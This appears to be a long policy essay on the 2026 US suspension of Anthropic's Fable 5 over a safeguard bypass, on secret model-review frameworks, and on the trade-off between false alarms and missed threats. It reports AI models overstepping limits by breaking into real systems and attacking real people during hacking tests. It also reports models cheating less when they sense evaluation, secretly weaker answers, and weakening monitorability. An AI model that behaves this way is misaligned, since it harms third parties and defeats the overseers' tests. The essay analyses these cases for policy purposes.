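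Transformer quotes another official, who gave Axios a somewhat different reason. The official said that the administration had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. If officials mainly wanted time for that work, no repair Anthropic made to Fable on 12 June would have satisfied them.

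Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government had given it only verbal evidence, and a demonstration it reviewed showed a few minor flaws that were already known. The bypass was narrow, giving access to one kind of behaviour. A universal bypass, which would give access to a wide range of hacking abilities, is far more dangerous, and no tester had found one for Fable. Anthropic warned that if a narrow bypass were enough for a recall, developers could hardly release any new frontier model.

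Anthropic later tested other models and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the flaws in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the other models were public, so anyone with the report could check it. The security expert Katie Moussouris read the report at Anthropic's request and concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. Anthropic also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing unit, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

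The public evidence on the flaw therefore favours Anthropic, since the government has released no test of its own. But that evidence covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable. Anthropic says the underlying model can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. It also expects someone will eventually find a universal bypass for models of this kind. An official who knew this might reasonably treat a small failure as a warning of a larger one. GPT-5.5 may have had the same small failure but been less able to find and exploit software flaws, which would make a larger failure less dangerous.

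There is less evidence about Anthropic's conduct. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, points out that Sacks and Anthropic contradict each other on whether the company refused to repair the flaw, and that no public evidence shows who is right. The new filter shows that a repair was possible within about two weeks, but not whether one was possible in 90 minutes or whether Anthropic would have started work on it without the order.

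Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed measure of how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much it adds to what public tools can already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover it. Such a scale could help a government justify an order or a developer contest one. The companies drafting it sell the models it would apply to, so a government would be wise to check the thresholds.

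### Was Anthropic singled out?

Officials dealt with comparable models in different ways:

| Model | Status when officials intervened | What they did | How long the restriction lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | On the market | Nothing | None |
| Fable 5 | On the market for three days | Export control; Anthropic withdrew it worldwide | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | With selected partners | Same export control | 14 days for some US organisations, longer for others |
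| GPT-5.6 | Not yet released | Asked OpenAI to limit it to approved partners | 12 days |

The government's treatment of GPT-5.5 is the best evidence that it used its power selectively. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, but the order didn't cover it, and officials reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours. Krikorian reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. (*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) gives GPT-5.5 only one success.) A difference of one or two successes in ten could easily be luck. But Mythos Preview was older than Mythos 5, so the test doesn't show how far ahead of GPT-5.5 Mythos 5 was in June.

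The government's handling of GPT-5.6 suggests the opposite. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict the model to a small group of government-approved partners because, according to a source, it had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before because he wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. OpenAI agreed and released a limited preview on 26 June. Altman called this "bad news" and told his staff that it was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

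Hostility to Anthropic can't explain why officials also held back its main competitor. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) takes the request to OpenAI as evidence that Anthropic wasn't a special case. That doesn't fully settle the question, because officials treated the two companies differently. OpenAI received a request before its launch and could serve some customers throughout, whereas Anthropic received an order after its launch and lost all its customers for the affected models. OpenAI had been discussing its release with officials since before the June order, which may explain the gentler treatment, though Anthropic had also given the government access before its launch. Officials also had a reason to look consistent, since by 25 June critics had been complaining of favouritism for nearly two weeks.

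Nobody has produced evidence that Jassy wanted the models withdrawn. Amazon's role invites suspicion because it competes with Anthropic in AI models, but it is also a large investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, so it stood to lose money from the shutdown. A company that finds a security problem in a partner's product also has good reason to report it. The procedure is more worrying than Amazon's motives, because a rival with worse intentions could make the same kind of complaint. According to CEPA, less than 24 hours passed between Amazon's complaint and the shutdown.

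It is also unclear who checked the complaint. Amazon is the only publicly identified technical source from before the letter, and the government has not disclosed whether its own experts tested the bypass first. CAISI would have been the obvious choice to test it, but that month officials told it to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while they carried out the executive order, according to the Wall Street Journal's account, as reported in Gizmodo. CAISI did test the new safeguards before Fable returned.

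The administration was already feuding with Anthropic over the Pentagon's two supply chain risk designations. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a judge later struck down one as retaliation, and Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD* describes the government's later win over the other. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, responded to the June order by boasting that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. His remark is good evidence of ill will in the cabinet, but another department sent the letter, and there is no public evidence that he influenced it. Other facts fit badly with a plan to destroy Anthropic. The NSA kept using Mythos, the administration had encouraged banks to adopt it, and the department that sent the letter let the company restore its products within three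 weeks.

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the same administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Outsiders still can't tell without Amazon's report, any government test of it, notes of the calls, and the reasons for leaving GPT-5.5 alone. Even these might not separate the two motives, because officials who were truly alarmed may also have been less patient with a company they disliked.

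### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said its recalled model had been available to hundreds of millions of people. No one has published an estimate of those users' total losses. Legion, a plaintiff, told the court that the harm to its business was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because competitors kept improving while its developers waited. No judge tested this claim. The order also interrupted safety research by a close ally, because Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to both models while it was evaluating them.

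Security defenders protested most loudly. More than 80 of them, led by Alex Stamos, called the shutdown reckless, arguing that attackers could find similar abilities elsewhere while defenders lost their tools. Krikorian writes that the Firefox browser team, with early access to Mythos Preview, fixed 271 bugs in a single release. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, whose programmers had repaired 97 of them.

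Those 97 repairs are about 6% of the total, so the projects already had far more known flaws than they could handle. Going 19 days without a tool that finds more would have done little immediate harm. Losing help with sorting and repairing them would have mattered more. Some early testers also kept Mythos Preview throughout. The withdrawal did hurt defenders, but the published figures don't show how many systems stayed vulnerable because of it.

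The benefits are just as hard to measure. If officials used the 19 days to harden government computers, they may have prevented serious attacks, but they have published no figures. Krikorian, a critic of the order, accepts that an export control can buy time. This one bought little time. On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Sacks, who had defended the shutdown in June, called this "concerning" and warned that America would lose the race if it bogged itself down.

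Some harmful effects of the order have outlasted it. Anthropic acknowledges that the new filter blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Foreign governments have also learned that Washington can cut off their access in an evening. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation relying on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". William Reinsch, a former head of American export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that strict controls lead buyers to look for alternatives and other countries to develop them, as happened with satellites and encryption. He thinks controls that are too loose are also dangerous, and he doubts that any technical fix will last.

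### A review system with secret terms

After June the government began to influence who could use a new model first, as well as whether a company could release it. In July it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse in which officials and companies look for software flaws and coordinate repairs. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House would also decide which companies got early access to new models. Until then Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own partners. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases and said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

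Officials finished the voluntary framework at the start of August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they went through it at the White House on 4 August with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but refused to publish it. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaks to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the models must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several agencies take part, so no single office is responsible for the result.

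The framework leaves out open models. That is partly realistic, since nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. But the review then applies only to models that a company can still withdraw, so a developer can avoid review by publishing its weights, which would be the worst way to release a dangerous model.

The tests and the threshold for coverage are classified, for good reason. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to pass, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the government. The other parts of the framework are not classified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", an official told The Next Web. A developer needs to know the deadline and which office decides in order to plan a release or contest a delay, and it is hard to see how an enemy could exploit either fact.

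The secrecy is worst for companies that weren't consulted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, but people in the industry told Semafor that firms nobody briefed may stay out of the review because they don't know what they would be joining. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about not being informed. Even the large companies may not have known much at first. In late June, Ball wrote in FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a developer had to do to get a powerful model released.

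Ball calls the system de facto licensing, as do Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute and the liberal Center for American Progress. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center argues that the June order works as a threat behind every later request. It imagines a president secretly naming his own party a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the opposition, or delaying one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which his family has invested. The Center has no evidence that either has happened, but argues that outsiders would be unable to tell. It accepts that another administration might also have acted against Mythos.

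Courts would quickly block a compulsory licence that had no basis in law, as Just Security argues, but a request is harder to challenge. OpenAI waited 12 days for a general release without receiving an order it could have contested, and the executive order says it creates no rights enforceable against the government. The administration can therefore get most of the effect of a licence without the hearings, written reasons and appeals that a licensing law would normally provide.

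On 7 August, the advocacy group Protect Democracy requested the full text under the Freedom of Information Act (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether a company in the review may share its model with a foreign government (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework itself.

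## How do the costs of false alarms compare with those of missed threats?

After Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards in June 2026, officials risked either leaving a dangerous model on sale or withdrawing one that would have done little harm. Any authority that stops developers in advance will sometimes make each of these mistakes, because it has to act on a probability of harm. How strong its evidence should be depends on how much harm each mistake does.

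### A rule for stopping

Let p be the probability that a project will cause a disaster if nobody stops it. Let L be the loss from a missed threat and C the loss from a false alarm, which includes the developer's lost income and the delay to useful products. If the authority lets the project continue, the expected loss is p × L. If it stops the project, it loses C only if the project was harmless, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. Stopping is therefore better when pL > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

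p > C / (C + L)

| Cost of a missed threat, relative to a false alarm | Stop the developer if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times | 10% |
| 99 times | 1% |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% |
| 999,999 times | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

Criminal law treats false alarms as worse than missed threats. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91%.

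The larger the estimated loss from a missed threat (L), the weaker the evidence needed to justify stopping a developer. If L is human extinction, it might be millions of times the harm from a false alarm (C), and a one-in-a-million suspicion would be enough. Hardly any frontier developer could prove that its risk is lower than that. An official who wants to stop a particular company can therefore describe a worse disaster instead of exaggerating the test results. An official who sincerely fears extinction will also justify stopping companies on very weak evidence.

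One check on this is that the same L applies to every developer whose project could cause that disaster. If a one-in-a-million risk is enough to stop company B, it's enough to stop company A, whose risk is surely no lower than that. An official who stops only B must have some other reason, such as evidence that B's risk is much higher, and should have to state it.

The rule also assumes that stopping the project prevents the disaster, which may not be true if a rival will release a similar model three months later. If a stop works with probability s, the threshold rises to C / (C + sL). With L at 99 times C and a 10% chance that the stop works, the authority should act when the risk is above about 9%, instead of 1%.

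### Fourteen flags

The authority can't observe p. It has test results, and what a bad result means depends on how common dangerous projects are.

Suppose 5 of 100 projects are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. On average, it flags 4.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 harmless ones. About 68% of its flags are therefore false alarms, even though it classifies 90% of all projects correctly.

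If L is 99 times C, the threshold is 1%. The 14 flagged projects each have a 32% risk, so the authority should stop them all. The other 86 each have a risk of about 0.6% and may continue. But if L is more than 171 times C, the threshold falls below 0.6%, and the authority should stop those too. If L is less than about twice C, it should let even the flagged projects continue. So this test can change the decision only when L is between about 2 and 171 times C. Anyone who takes L to be human extinction will put it far above that range, so for them a pass on this test is never enough reason to let a project continue. They should ask for a much better test or a halt to all 100 projects.

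If only one project in 1,000 is dangerous, about 0.9% of the projects flagged by the same test would be dangerous, which is below even the 1% threshold. A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first's. Both tests would flag about five of the original 100 projects, about four of them dangerous. But nearly one dangerous project in five would now be missed, up from one in ten. And if the same trick works against both tests, the second adds nothing.

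Real searches can be far more lopsided. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests, although their instructions said that everything was a simulation. To look for more, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million of them. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious, which is one for every 2.3 million flags. This did little harm, because a flag led only to a closer look. It would have been absurd if each flag had shut something down. (An earlier and much smaller scan had missed one of the four, because it overlooked a set of transcripts.)

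### The Baxstrom patients

An authority seldom learns how many false alarms it has raised, because it can't observe what the projects it stopped would have done. Preventive detention has the same problem, but a US Supreme Court ruling in 1966 unintentionally created an experiment. New York had kept Johnnie Baxstrom in a hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended. The Court ruled that the state's procedure had denied him equal protection of the law, and the state had to move nearly 1,000 patients in a similar position to ordinary mental hospitals.

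*The Community Adjustment and Criminal Activity of the Baxstrom Patients* (1972) followed the patients for four years. By then about half were still in civil hospitals, 27% were living in the community and 14% had died. Only 3% were in a prison or back in a hospital for the criminally insane.

In one sample, 14 of the 98 patients whom hospitals released were later violent towards somebody. Age and criminal record were the best predictors. Of the 36 patients who were under 50 and had a more serious record, 11 were violent, compared with 3 of the other 62. That is a good result for a prediction of this kind. Yet if the state had detained those 36, it would have made 28 mistakes, by locking up 25 people who did no harm and releasing 3 who did. If it had assumed that nobody was dangerous, it would have made 14 mistakes, by releasing all 14 patients who became violent.

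Counting mistakes in this way treats them all as equally bad. Under the stopping rule, detaining the 36 is right if preventing one patient's violence is worth detaining about 2.3 harmless people. Many people would accept that exchange to prevent a murder, but far fewer would to prevent a punch.

The Baxstrom figures probably understate how dangerous the patients were and overstate how accurately that danger could be predicted. The patients were mostly middle-aged and had spent an average of 14 years in institutions. Hospital staff chose whom to release, presumably starting with the safest, so 14 in 98 may be too low for the whole group. The cut-offs for age and record came from the same 98 people, so they would probably be less accurate for new patients.

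Still, it took a court order to reveal that most of these people could live outside a maximum-security hospital. A state can survive the risk of releasing such patients because one violent patient hurts a few people at most, but an authority that fears an engineered pandemic can't release its suspects to find out whether they are dangerous.

### How good are the tests in late 2026?

The 90% and 10% in the example are invented, and nobody can replace them with real figures. Doctors measure a medical test's accuracy by comparing its results with patients whose illness they later confirm. There has been no AI catastrophe, so there are no confirmed cases to compare a safety test with.

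Engineers can sometimes judge a risk without confirmed cases. If a car withstands a crash at 100 km/h, they can be confident it will withstand one at 50 km/h because they understand the physics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that AI has no comparable theory. A model may therefore pass a benchmark and still behave unsafely in daily use, and there is no reliable way to estimate how large that risk could be.

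Unlike cars in a crash test, AI models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-source developers did better than its predecessors. Models also raise the possibility that they are being tested without being asked. As Li and colleagues note, Anthropic reported that the rate at which an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did this rose from 20% to 80% over its training.

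Watching AI agents at work is also getting harder, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 2 December 2026 with a technical report. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

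Suspicion spoils a test only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence that it does is mixed. The blogger peralice (2026) reports the most striking result in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, after giving models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% without it and 53% with it). This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an inspector who watched ten independent attempts would have a 98% chance of seeing at least one case of cheating at the 34% rate, but only about a 50% chance at the 7% rate.

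Anthropic's own audits offer similar evidence. In 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts, the company found internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gives little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

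In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the others. But *SayDo* found no systematic effect of this suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that the "correct" answer might be to refuse a hazardous pour, but it went ahead because it guessed that the test called for pouring.

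Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose moved the results substantially in one direction, and telling it a wrong purpose moved them substantially in the other. So a model may fail because it has misunderstood what the testers want, and an authority that acted on the failure would be raising a false alarm. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Transluce, an outside research group, agreed in November to spend six weeks checking the company's alignment tests (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with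 OpenAI*).

A model's belief that nothing was real does not excuse every failure, though. During a hacking test at UK AISI in July, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results with other companies' models and advises testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model believed it was in a simulation. That seems right, since a model that wrongly concludes its targets are simulated is dangerous too.

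The developers admit much of this. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains the shortcomings of each. Using several methods is sensible, but an authority that needs to know whether a risk is above or below 1% can't yet find out from any of them. For example, Anthropic's report argues that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely", which one reader may take to mean 5% and another 0.1%.

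### Iraq before 1991 and in 2003

Governments made both mistakes about Iraq within about twelve years. Iraq had joined the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited the sites it declared. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, explains that the inspectors were only meant to verify what a state had declared. For a decade, they did not detect Iraq's secret weapons programme, much of which was in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre. The press had speculated about secret work, but the IAEA had no hard information. The world focused on the programme only after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

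After the war that followed, the UN Security Council gave the inspectors the right to go anywhere and question anyone. By early 1994 they had removed all the material usable in a bomb and destroyed the buildings designed for the programme. Inspections stopped in December 1998. Baute, who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, recalls that over the next four years people accepted worst-case readings of vague intelligence because nobody on the ground could check them.

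The inspectors returned in November 2002. On 7 March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme but needed more time to finish. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and found no stockpiles of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The war and the violence that followed killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians. Historians still argue about how sincerely the leaders who ordered the invasion believed their own claims.

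The missed threat made the false alarm more likely. Iraq's weapons program had advanced far in secret between 1987 and 1990, so four years without inspections looked ominous in 2002, and a report that inspectors had found nothing reassured people less than it should have. An AI authority that once overlooked a dangerous project would probably react the same way to the next suspicious one.

Invading was also badly out of proportion, even though a small p may seem to justify acting when L is a nuclear attack. C was a war, whereas a few more months of inspections would have done very little harm and would have shown whether p was really high. Baute has an interest in saying that inspections work, but the invaders found no active nuclear weapons program, which supports him. Still, the IAEA had warned in 1997 that no search of a whole country can rule out something easily hidden, and that how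 much doubt to accept is a policy decision.

### Making false alarms cheaper

A less drastic measure lowers the cost of a false alarm (C), so an authority can reasonably act on weaker evidence. Suppose a model earns its developer $20 million a day and the feared disaster would cost $100 billion. If we count only the developer's lost income, a two-week halt costs $280 million, and the risk of disaster must be above 0.28% to justify it. A year-long ban costs $7.3 billion, which raises the threshold to 6.8%.

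A two-week order prevents a disaster only if somebody uses the two weeks, for instance to repeat a test or repair a safeguard. UK AISI did this to itself after the incident with Mythos 5. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and named what it would change before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a rethink of how it designed the tests. By 1 October it had made the changes and could resume most of the work, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A developer under a government order would find such a list just as useful, because it would know what to do to get the order lifted. (The order against Anthropic's models in June lasted 19 days, and nobody has added up what it cost.)

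An official can renew a two-week order 25 times, which does about as much harm as a year-long ban, without anyone having to show that the risk was above 6.8%. The threshold for each renewal should therefore depend on the total length of the halt so far. An authority is also tempted to issue more orders when each one does little harm, so its false alarms may do as much harm in total as before.

Some measures impose so little burden that a false alarm hardly matters. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a duty to register large projects with the government has little downside, while a ban on deploying a model calls for careful analysis of costs and benefits. Audits fall in between. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that people differ in how many needlessly burdensome audits they would accept to avoid leaving a dangerous company unexamined. This is the same trade-off between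 C and L, but C is much smaller.

### Punishing the messenger

Much of what an authority knows about a model comes from its developer. Anthropic publicly reported its four break-ins and disclosed in writing that Fable was giving secretly weaker answers. If disclosures like these lead to a shutdown, other developers will learn not to make them.

In the example with 100 projects, suppose half of the dangerous projects the test catches are caught only because the developer reported something. If those developers stop reporting, the test catches 2.25 dangerous projects instead of 4.5. The number it misses rises more than fivefold, from 0.5 to 2.75. The number of false alarms doesn't fall, because the developers of harmless projects had nothing to hide.

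A developer that cares only about money will report a flaw if reporting costs less than the expected penalty for hiding it. Suppose a hidden flaw has a 10% chance of being discovered. If reporting it leads to the two-week halt, which costs $280 million, the penalty for hiding it has to exceed $2.8 billion to make reporting the less expensive choice. If reporting it leads to the year-long ban, which costs $7.3 billion, the penalty has to exceed $73 billion, which could bankrupt most developers. Short halts therefore reduce missed threats as well as the cost of false alarms.

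American aviation has a partial solution. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to NASA's confidential scheme can usually escape a fine or suspension, unless there was an accident or a crime. An AI authority could likewise promise not to fine a developer for a flaw it reported, while still halting the model until the flaw was fixed. The halt would protect the public, and although the developer would dislike it, it would know that concealing the flaw would be worse. Outsiders' willingness to report flaws matters too. Amazon's report to the White House set off the June shutdown within a day, and the next researcher who finds a way past a partner's safeguards may hesitate to mention it.

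### The price of holding the power

So far the only costs have been those of particular decisions. But an authority that can stop developers may also entrench itself or the company it favours, even if it judges most projects correctly. It is worth having only if

ΔR · L > F + q · M

ΔR is how much the authority reduces the probability of catastrophe, and F is the expected loss from its false alarms. The last term accounts for the danger of the power itself, where q is how much the authority raises the chance of entrenchment and M is the loss if that happens.

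Suppose that the authority cuts the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, raises the risk of entrenchment by one, and does almost no harm through false alarms. It is then worth having if the harm from entrenchment (M) is less than twice the harm from the catastrophe (L). But ignoring false alarms is a major simplification. If L is only 99 times the harm from one false alarm (C), a two-point cut in risk is worth about 2C, so two false alarms would cancel the whole benefit.

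The break-even point is also very sensitive to the probabilities, and nobody can say which values are closest to the truth. If q is a tenth of a point instead of one point, break-even rises to M = 20L. If q stays at one point but ΔR is a fifth of a point, break-even drops to M = 0.2L.

ΔR is unknown because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is without the authority, or how much of the danger would move to developers that it can't reach. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, goes further. He argues that a drug's risks are bounded and measurable, while a language model's behaviour involves "unknown unknowns" to which nobody can attach a probability, so a government certificate would offer a false sense of security. He would rely instead on companies' own incentives and on lawsuits over actual harm. His warning against trusting certificates is fair, but the government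 still has to decide whether to let a model through, and if it lets every model through, it is guessing that p is below the threshold. Developers can also learn from lawsuits only about harms that leave someone able to sue and someone able to pay damages.

There is even less evidence for estimating q. No AI authority has existed long enough for anyone to see whether it entrenched itself, and the studies of emergency powers and the history of coups concern governments with quite different tools. Estimating q also requires comparing the risk of entrenchment with an authority to the risk without one. Without an authority, a company might pull ahead and entrench itself, or a frightened government might seize emergency powers after a catastrophe that an authority would have prevented. If those dangers are large enough, q is negative, meaning the authority makes entrenchment less likely. An authority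 that exempts one favoured company probably has a much higher q than one that treats every developer alike.

### How bad is entrenchment compared with catastrophe?

Even people who agreed on every probability could disagree about M and L, because comparing them depends on moral views. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a good life counts as 1, death as 0, and life under a permanent dictatorship as 0.4. Each person then loses 1 in the catastrophe and 0.6 under the dictatorship.

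If the catastrophe would kill everyone and the dictatorship would rule everyone, M is 0.6L. That is well below 2L, so the authority is worth having, given the probabilities above. M would reach 2L only if life under the dictatorship counted as −1, meaning it was as bad as an ordinary life is good. Few real regimes have been that cruel to most of their subjects, though some imaginable ones might be.

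The result changes completely if the catastrophe is a pandemic that kills 100 million people. A worldwide dictatorship over 8 billion people would then be 48 times as bad as the catastrophe, and the authority would clearly not be worth the risk. A dictatorship over only the roughly 340 million people of the United States would still be about twice as bad (M ≈ 2L). Supporters who justify the authority by the risk of extinction, but use it against models that could at worst help cause a pandemic, are therefore relying on the wrong calculation.

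The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of people, because it would also end all the history that might have followed. On that view, L is enormous if the catastrophe is extinction. A dictatorship that lasted forever would spoil the same future, so M would grow in proportion. But if the dictatorship fell after a century, its harm would be tiny by comparison, and the case for the authority would be overwhelming.

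Other people think that never being born harms nobody. On this view, extinction harms only the people alive at the time, while a dictatorship also harms every generation that grows up under it. If the harm to each generation is 0.6L and the population stays steady, M exceeds 2L by the fourth generation.

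## What oversight could keep a national authority from being abused?

Nobody can measure how much a containment authority would raise the chance of entrenchment, but legislators can lower that chance by the way they design it. A good design would give even a developer that loses its case some reason to accept the outcome. For that, the authority has to meet five conditions:

- the legislature has granted the power in a law;
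- the authority publishes its reasons;
- it treats similar models alike;
- the developer gets a chance to answer;
- elected politicians can remove the officials who decide, and voters can remove the politicians.

The need for a law is well established in the United States. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled 55 days later that Congress had not given him this power, and he returned the mills. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that no American agency now has general power to approve or block AI models. Courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance, and existing laws such as the Defense Production Act are meant to secure supplies, not to restrict software. Even a new law might have limited reach,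 because *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that the Court's rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

The forced withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 met few of the five conditions. Its legal basis was doubtful, and the Cato Institute (2026) complained that the industry could not have expected the government to use export controls.

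### A standard that an official can fail to meet

In 1963, a city ordinance in Birmingham, Alabama, let officials refuse a parade permit if they thought "public welfare" or "convenience" required it. The city convicted the civil rights leader Fred Shuttlesworth of marching without a permit. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the ordinance gave officials no definite standard, but it did not do so until 1969.

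The Phrase "significant risk of catastrophe" could be stretched just as easily. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would therefore restrict the power to block a model to four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The framework Anthropic published with the essay suggests a tighter limit, a checklist of reports and evaluations under which the agency could not act on its own view of the danger.

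An official who wanted to punish a critic would then need an evaluator's help, or a real lapse by the developer. But if the agency learned from spies that a model was dangerous and the evaluator disagreed, the agency could do nothing. A fixed list of risks may also be the wrong list. Amodei says Anthropic has had this problem with its own voluntary rules, which can put 95% of the effort into requirements that hardly matter while missing some of the biggest dangers. Congress could let the agency add a risk for, say, six months and require a vote to keep it on the list.

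A clear standard does not prevent abuse if officials apply it only to people they dislike. In the 1880s, San Francisco required permits for laundries in wooden buildings, which were a real fire risk. The city refused about 200 Chinese applicants and accepted all but one of about 80 non-Chinese applicants. The Supreme Court held in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) that such enforcement was unconstitutional, even if the ordinance itself looked fair. Anthropic's framework would hold all models of equivalent capability to the same standards. The agency could show that it had done so by running the same test on every comparable model before stopping one, and publishing which of them passed. Under this procedure, officials would have had to explain in June why they took no action against GPT-5.5.

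### Testers, deciders and competitors

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and license reactors. Critics, including some of its own scientists, accused it of playing down doubts about emergency cooling systems. In 1974 Congress broke up the agency and gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry found that some of the old promotional attitude had survived in the new commission. Later critics thought the commission was too restrictive, because it approved no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. Weak demand and high costs explain much of that gap, but the regulator's incentives had also changed, because the public blames an agency that only regulates for accidents and gives it no credit for electricity.

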